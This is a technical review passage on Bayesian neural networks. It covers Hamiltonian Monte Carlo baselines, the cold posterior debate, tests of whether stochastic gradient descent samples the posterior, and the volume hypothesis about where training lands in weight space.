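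When the NNGP is the process that generated the data, no predictor, including a finite network, can have a lower expected squared error than the NNGP's posterior mean. When the data came from a different process, finite networks often predicted better, and their advantage grew as that process differed more from the NNGP. Yao and colleagues trace this to the heavier tails of a finite network's prior, which make large contributions at any frequency more probable. When they filtered the high frequencies out of that prior, predictions got worse. Real data never come exactly from an NNGP, so these results give a reason to expect some finite Bayesian networks to predict better than their infinite-width limits.

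How closely finite networks match their infinite-width limit also depends on the scaling. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) compares Langevin-trained networks of several widths with the infinite-width predictions. Under the ordinary scaling, the networks' loss varied with width and differed from the NNGP's. Networks of the same widths closely matched their own infinite-width limit under a scaling that lets hidden layers keep adapting.

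### A reference sampler

In larger networks, the question is what the posterior predicts in the first place. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) gives the most trustworthy answer available. It treats the weights as the position of a particle and gives each weight a momentum p, drawn afresh from a standard Gaussian. The particle then slides without friction over the energy surface:

dw/dt = p, dp/dt = −∇U(w)/T

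The total U/T + ½‖p‖² stays constant along the exact path. A computer approximates the path with small "leapfrog" steps, each of which needs a gradient on the full data set, so the total drifts a little. A Metropolis test at the end of the path corrects for the drift. It accepts the new weights with probability e^(−Δ) if the total has risen by Δ, and always if it has fallen.

A path with one step of size ε moves the weights to w − (ε²/2T)∇U + εp, which is exactly a Langevin step with η = ε²/(2T). Longer paths help because the particle keeps its direction instead of wandering. Under the prior alone, each weight oscillates with period 2πσ_w, and after a quarter of a period its value no longer depends on where it started.

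Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC with quarter-period paths on a 20-layer residual network and 40,960 CIFAR-10 images in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* With a prior variance of 1/5 and steps of 0.00001, one path took 70,248 steps. Langevin dynamics with moves of the same size would need about four billion steps to become nearly independent of its starting point. Three chains of 290 paths each took over 60 million passes through the data, spread over 512 of Google's TPU chips. They left out data augmentation because it is unclear how the likelihood should account for randomly altered images.

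| Method | Accuracy (%) | Same answer as HMC (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 |
| 50 ordinarily trained networks, averaged | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 |
| One ordinarily trained network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

For HMC, the second column compares one chain with the other two. The Bayesian average beat a single trained network by six points, and averaging 50 ordinary networks gave five of those six. These accuracies are low by current standards because the experiments omitted data augmentation, so they are useful for comparing methods but are a poor guide to the best achievable result.

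SGLD used 10,000 passes over the training data and came within 0.3 percentage points of the reference accuracy. But it disagreed with HMC on 8.5% of the test images, while HMC chains disagreed with each other on 6%. An ensemble with no Bayesian sampling agreed with HMC just as often as SGLD did. On this evidence, SGLD finds a good predictor that is close to the posterior average but distinct from it.

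Izmailov and colleagues checked their HMC chains by comparing the spread of predictions across chains with the spread within each chain. The two nearly matched for 91% of the class probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews classified with a recurrent network. Some individual weights, however, clearly had not mixed. This suggests that outputs mix before weights do, but no diagnostic can rule out that the chains missed a region holding most of the probability.

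The surprising results are in the table's last column, for images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. There HMC did only about as well as a single trained network, and every other method that takes less computation than HMC did better. A plausible reason is that weights the data don't constrain keep their prior spread under the posterior, whereas ordinary training with weight decay shrinks them. Corruption can activate these weights, which then add random signals to each sampled network. This explanation fits another result from Izmailov and colleagues: sampling at a lower temperature, which also narrows the prior, made the predictions considerably more robust.

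### Sampling larger networks

HMC at this scale takes too much computation for everyday prediction, and later work has looked for samplers that need less. In *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025), Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues train several networks in the ordinary way and then start a short chain from each. The weights move at constant speed, and the gradient and the noise change only their direction. Each chain uses 120,000 gradient computations, compared with about 1.1 million for a self-tuning form of HMC. On a protein data set, sampling took 20 minutes instead of 153, and the predictions were slightly better.

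Sommer and colleagues' largest network, a text classifier with attention layers, had 106,190 weights. The sampled average classified 78.8% of reviews correctly, compared with 78.6% for the plain ensemble from which sampling started. The gain was larger for a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, where accuracy rose from 86.3% to 88.5%. Better accuracy doesn't show that the samples follow the posterior, because the method skips HMC's acceptance test and chains that start at trained solutions may explore only the regions that training finds. Sommer and colleagues also found that sampling time grew with the square of the number of training examples, and they left mini-batches to later work.

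Samplers still have trouble with mini-batches. In *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026) propose a sampler that restricts how mini-batch noise enters each update. It stayed stable in regression and classification tests where SGLD failed, including tests with heavy-tailed gradient noise. *From Global to Local* cites this difficulty as a reason to sample the posterior only near one trained solution.

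### The dispute over cold posteriors

For classification with the usual cross-entropy loss, the Bayesian posterior has temperature T = 1. Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks sampled at this temperature predicted worse than a single network trained by SGD, and that lowering the temperature made their predictions much better. They named this the cold posterior effect.

The cold posterior effect calls into question whether the prescribed posterior predicts well. It doesn't contradict the claim that noisy training samples the Gibbs distribution, because that claim holds at any temperature. If the prior and the likelihood describe the data and the sampler is exact, no other temperature should do better on average. A cold posterior effect therefore means that at least one of the likelihood, the prior and the sampler is wrong.

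Data augmentation could explain the cold posterior effect by making the likelihood wrong. Training uses many versions of each image, but the loss counts each image once, so the posterior is wider than the evidence warrants. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel and colleagues' code and found that the effect disappeared when they switched augmentation off. But Wenzel and colleagues had also seen the effect on film reviews, where flips and crops can't be the reason. On film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues' own HMC runs were most accurate at T = 1 among the temperatures they tried.

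Curated labels would have a similar effect. Suppose the makers of a data set keep an image only when three people independently choose the same label. If each would choose it with probability p, all three do so with probability p³. The likelihood should then be raised to the third power, as it is at a temperature of one third. The standard likelihood omits this power and so treats clean labels as if they were noisy.

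**The prior** is a third possible cause of the cold posterior effect. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) reviews earlier work in which heavy-tailed priors improved predictions and weakened the effect under mini-batch sampling. By contrast, Izmailov and colleagues used HMC on film reviews and found accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% for three families of prior.

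Cheng and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without augmentation, using four priors, seven approximate inference methods and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior hardly changed the effect of temperature, but the choice of method did. Mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, needed temperatures far below 1, while temperature hardly affected ensembles of networks that repel one another in weight space. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) helps explain why mean-field inference benefits from cooling, showing that the independence assumption can make predictions too uncertain and that a lower temperature partly corrects for this.

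So augmentation isn't necessary for the effect, and a poor approximation can produce it. But Cheng and colleagues note that earlier researchers found the effect can persist even when the model treats augmentation in a principled way, so no single cause accounts for every case. The effect also occurs outside supervised learning. *Priors Matter* (2025) studied agents that learn simple video games by trial and error, and found higher scores at lower temperatures across 50 random seeds. These agents start with very little data, when the prior matters most.

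Cheng and colleagues advise practitioners to tune the temperature on validation data before trying other priors. Their study doesn't show how well the exact posterior would predict, because none of their seven methods samples from it. For networks of realistic size, the HMC runs on film reviews still come closest to a direct test, but they cover only one architecture and one data set.

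## Does ordinary stochastic gradient descent land where the posterior says it should?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) without injected noise is not guaranteed to sample the posterior, because mini-batch noise has the wrong shape and training usually stops early. It could still come close in practice, but the accuracy comparisons in the previous section can't settle whether it does. A sharper test is to train the same network many times from different random initial weights and measure the share of runs that end at a given function. If SGD behaves like a Bayesian sampler, that share should equal the function's posterior probability.

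*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) makes functions countable by defining a function as the list of labels that a network gives to 100 fixed test images from a two-class problem. Two networks count as the same function if they label all 100 images alike, even if their weights are very different. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible lists, and a large network can fit the training data perfectly while producing any of them.

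### A million runs on a hundred digits

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network a million times to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They used the squared loss with targets of +1 and −1, batches of 32 and a step size of 0.01. They stopped each run after the first pass through the data that left the network classifying every training image correctly, then used the sign of its output to label each test image.

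They computed the posterior using the NNGP of the same architecture, with an assumed noise variance of 0.002. They drew the outputs on all 100 test images jointly from the Gaussian process posterior, took the signs, and repeated this a million times as well. They sampled because the posterior mean would give only one labelling.

The two lists of frequencies matched closely. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. Their frequencies typically agreed to within a factor of ten, whereas the average probability of a labelling is 10⁻³⁰. The two methods found 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The mean test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

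Only about one in 10²⁵ of all possible labellings has three errors or fewer, so both methods concentrate on a tiny, unusually accurate fraction of them. Mingard and colleagues conclude that good generalisation comes mainly from the untrained network's prior, which strongly favours simple functions, and that SGD adds a smaller correction.

They also drew ten million samples from the NTK ensemble, which describes very wide networks trained without noise. Its mean error was 1.69%, between the other two. But the functions it produced carried only 77.5% of the posterior's probability and 65.8% of SGD's, because the ensemble put much of its probability on a single labelling with two errors. Real SGD resembled the NNGP more than the NTK, the reverse of what the theory of noise-free training suggests. Mingard and colleagues suspect that the mismatch arises because the NTK assumes an infinitesimal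 step size. The width may matter too, because a network with ten training examples for every hidden unit in a layer need not stay close to its linear approximation.

The correlation also appeared with four other optimisers, with convolutional networks on clothing images and with a recurrent network on film reviews, though it was often looser. Some of these tests provide only limited evidence. A convolutional network with pooling gave the same labelling more than 99% of the time under both SGD and the Gaussian process, so there was almost no distribution to compare. On a small set of ionosphere radar measurements, the functions found by both methods accounted for 99.8% of the optimiser's probability but only 43.1% of the posterior's, so the posterior also covered many functions that training did not find.

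### How far the agreement goes

A hundred images is a small sample, and most of them are easy to classify. Mingard and colleagues found that the chance of a wrong label varies by many orders of magnitude between images, and that errors on different images are nearly independent. The probability of a whole labelling is therefore roughly the product of 100 separate probabilities, most of them very close to 0 or 1. Ten uncertain images are enough to generate 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings, so agreement on 913 functions may only reflect agreement about a handful of badly written digits. Any two competent classifiers would agree to some extent for this reason, though the NTK ensemble's poorer match shows that they can still differ.

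Small differences would also add up on a larger test set. If the hundred images are typical, a network trained by SGD would make about 188 errors on 10,000 images and a posterior draw about 161. If errors were independent, each count would vary by about 13 from one network to the next, so the two averages would be roughly two standard deviations apart. Measuring this directly isn't feasible at that size, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed.

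A more basic limit is that the experiment never sampled the posterior of the network it trained. It used a Gaussian process instead, an approximation that requires a width much larger than the number of examples. Here there were about ten examples per unit, and Baglioni and colleagues found the infinite-width formula inaccurate even at a few examples per unit. The experiment therefore shows that SGD lands close to the NNGP posterior, but not that it lands close to the posterior of a network with 1,024 units per layer, which may be different.

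The evidence that the probabilities agree in size, and not just in rank, comes mostly from experiments with the squared loss. With the cross-entropy loss, the posterior has no exact formula, and Mingard and colleagues used an approximation that underestimates probabilities. To correct for this, they multiplied every value by a constant so that the values summed to one. The constant was 3.59 for the fully connected network on digits, 97 for the ionosphere data and 115,000 for the recurrent network. After the correction, the functions that training reached more often had higher posterior estimates, but those estimates did not match how often training reached them.

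Training settings also shift the distribution, although the posterior doesn't depend on them. With the cross-entropy loss and batches of 128, the mean error was 1.02% with RMSprop, 2.20% with Adam and 2.63% with Adagrad. For Adam, the mean error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size increased from 32 to 512. These differences of a percentage point or two are small compared with the 50% error of random guessing, but the 2.6-fold difference in error between RMSprop and Adagrad is large for someone choosing an optimiser.

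Stopping at zero training error leaves the weights little time to settle into any long-run distribution. When training continued for 64 more passes through the data with the cross-entropy loss, the scatter around the posterior estimates shrank. Mingard and colleagues doubt that Langevin dynamics explains their result, because it may need a prohibitively long time to reach equilibrium. They argue instead from volumes in weight space. A function's posterior probability measures how much of weight space produces it, and its SGD probability measures how much of weight space leads to it under training. If the volumes of different functions vary by dozens of orders of magnitude, training will very probably reach a function with an enormous volume from a large share of starting points, and the details of the optimiser will change that share only by modest factors.

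On this account, agreement should weaken when the posterior is less lopsided, and it does. With 1,000 training images instead of 10,000, only about 40% of the Adagrad runs ended at a function that posterior sampling also produced. With 20% of the training labels randomised, the mean error was 13.4% for the optimiser and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both found accounted for 99.3% of the posterior's probability but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. Part of that gap may arise because the optimiser had to fit every wrong label before it stopped, while the Gaussian process needed only to come close to the targets on average.

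### The volume hypothesis

The volume argument is also called the volume hypothesis, which Chiang and colleagues put forward in 2022. They proposed that weights that fit the training data and generalise well fill far more of weight space than weights that fit the data and generalise badly. If so, any reasonable optimiser is likely to end at weights that generalise well, and SGD needs no special bias towards them.

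Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that training samples from the Bayesian posterior. They think this is probably false for real networks. It holds in principle for SGLD, but only after unrealistically long runs, and ordinary optimisers distribute the weights wrongly even within a single low-loss valley. The weaker version is only that the chance of training ending in a given valley is proportional to the prior probability of the whole valley.

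To measure volume, they estimated the probability that weights drawn from the initial distribution would give a network whose outputs nearly match those of a particular trained one. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimate is one in 10 to the power 360 million. Overfitted networks had smaller volumes than networks that generalised well, as the hypothesis predicts. These estimates don't measure how often training reaches each kind of network, so they can't by themselves separate the effect of volume from a preference built into the optimiser.

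### Guessing weights until they fit

The most direct test is rejection sampling, which Hron and colleagues used on small regression problems and which needs no gradients or Gaussian process. When the likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise, this means drawing random weights and keeping the network only if it labels every training example correctly.

The number of guesses required limits this method. A random labelling of 32 examples in two classes is right once in 2³² (about four billion) tries. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, therefore used only two-class problems with at most 32 training images. Chiang and colleagues had used the same method and reported that guessed networks generalise about as well as trained ones.

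Peleg and Hein traced that finding to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, which makes a network's outputs very large. Once such a network classifies the training images correctly, its cross-entropy loss is almost zero, so the gradient vanishes and SGD effectively stops. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, and 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method, SGD from those weights averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard, smaller starting scale, SGD reached 96.3%. The scale makes no difference to guessing, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant doesn't change the sign of the network's output.

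They also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training data. Continued training improved test accuracy in almost every case, so SGD moves away from typical perfect fits towards rarer, better ones. Making the networks wider helped SGD, but left the guessed networks about as accurate as before and didn't change the chance that a guess fits the data. Extra depth made the guessed networks worse, and SGD either got worse too or stayed level, which suggests that the architecture causes the decline.

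The all-or-nothing likelihood matters here because it accepts a network that gets a label right by even the narrowest margin. Suppose that under the prior the outputs at a training input and a test input are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.6, and that the correct label is positive for both. Among networks with any positive output at the training input, 70% are right at the test input. That share rises to 77% among networks with an output of exactly 1 at the training input, and to 93% among those with an output of 2. Peleg and Hein found that SGD produces networks with larger margins than guessing does. Noisy training on the squared loss also pulls outputs towards their targets, not just to the correct side of zero. So the 13-point gap counts against the idea that SGD picks a perfect fit at random, but it is weaker evidence about how SGD compares with the posterior that Langevin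 training would sample.

### Counting networks instead of guessing them

Beyond a few dozen examples, guessing is hopeless, but an algorithm from statistical physics can estimate the relevant volumes without waiting for lucky draws. The Wang-Landau algorithm keeps a running estimate g of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It works as follows:

1. Change a few weights at random and compute the new training and test accuracy.
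2. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if that ratio exceeds 1.
3. Multiply g for the current combination by a factor slightly above 1.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, move the factor closer to 1 and continue.

The walk avoids combinations it has already found to be common, so it visits extremely rare ones, such as a perfect fit, as often as the rest. Among the combinations with zero training error, the one with the largest g gives the test accuracy of a typical network that fits the data.

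Yang, Zhang and colleagues used versions of this algorithm in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability* (2025) and reached the opposite conclusion to Peleg and Hein. They treated the weights as the positions of atoms and the training loss as their energy, and confined each weight to a range of ±2/√N, where N is the width. At each level of training loss, they compared the most common test performance among networks with that loss to the average result of tuned SGD. On 250 handwritten digits in ten classes, with a convolutional network of 362 weights, typical networks at a training loss of 0.04 had a test accuracy of about 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. Typical networks also did better on predicting house prices and telling deer from frogs, and slightly better or equally well on predicting a property of polymers. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural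 network* (2022), a study of small networks, also found that typical networks were much more accurate than trained ones, and that their accuracy rose with depth.

As a check, Yang and colleagues simulated the digit network directly using a form of Langevin training, with momentum, friction and random noise at a temperature of 0.005. Test accuracy climbed slowly towards 76%, even among moments with nearly the same training loss, so the improvement did not come only from a better fit. This is unusually direct evidence that noisy training, given time, can reach a different and better solution than SGD. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a follow-up on networks that memorise first and generalise much later, compares training with ordinary optimisers to cooling a liquid so fast that it freezes into a disordered glass.

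The advantage shrank as the networks grew. On a regression problem with 250 training points, it disappeared at a width of 1,000. That comparison used Adam because SGD did much worse. On house prices, the advantage had almost disappeared at a width of 100.

### Does the amount of data explain the disagreement?

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that the two sides disagree because each used a different amount of data. They tested this by counting networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, using 30, 300 and 600 training images in ten classes. The base model had one convolutional layer and about 76,000 weights. A deeper model had a second convolutional layer, and a wider one had twice as many units in its hidden fully connected layer.

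Each cell below gives test accuracy in per cent for a typical network that fits the data, then for gradient training on the full data set, then for gradient training with mini-batches:

| Training images | Base | Deeper | Wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 |
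| MNIST, 600 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 30 | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 300 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 600 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

Gradient training's lead shrank in all twelve comparisons when the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, it shrank in eight and grew in four, but the growth was within the spread between training runs. The distribution of test accuracy among perfect fits also narrowed with more data. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture increasingly determines the outcome as data accumulate.

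Their trend is real, but it does not reproduce the reversal that Yang and colleagues found, since gradient training stayed ahead in every cell of the table by at least 5.4 points. Some of the narrowing also occurs because accuracies bunch together as they rise. With 30 MNIST images, the typical base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

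The amount of data can't be the whole explanation either. Yang and colleagues used 250 digits in their MNIST experiment, close to the 300 in the middle rows, yet typical networks did better than trained ones there and worse here. They also found a clear advantage for typical networks with just 40 training points, though on a problem with only two input features. The trained networks differed more between the two MNIST experiments, at 68% there and about 80% here, than the typical ones, at 76% and about 69%. Yang and colleagues trained a network of 362 weights, about two hundred times smaller than the base model here. Peleg and Hein found that width helps SGD but not guessing, which would produce this pattern, so the size of the network probably accounts for much of the disagreement.

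Binary weights limit the result in other ways. A weight that can only be +1 or −1 can't shrink, so weight decay has no role, and it can't change in the small steps that Langevin dynamics takes. The gradient-trained networks used BinaryConnect, a method that computes outputs with binary weights during training, so part of the measured gap may reflect how well BinaryConnect works. The counts are also slow to produce. With 600 images, the longest run took 645 hours, almost four weeks. That data set was about seventeen times smaller than the one on which Mingard and colleagues found close agreement between SGD and the Gaussian process.
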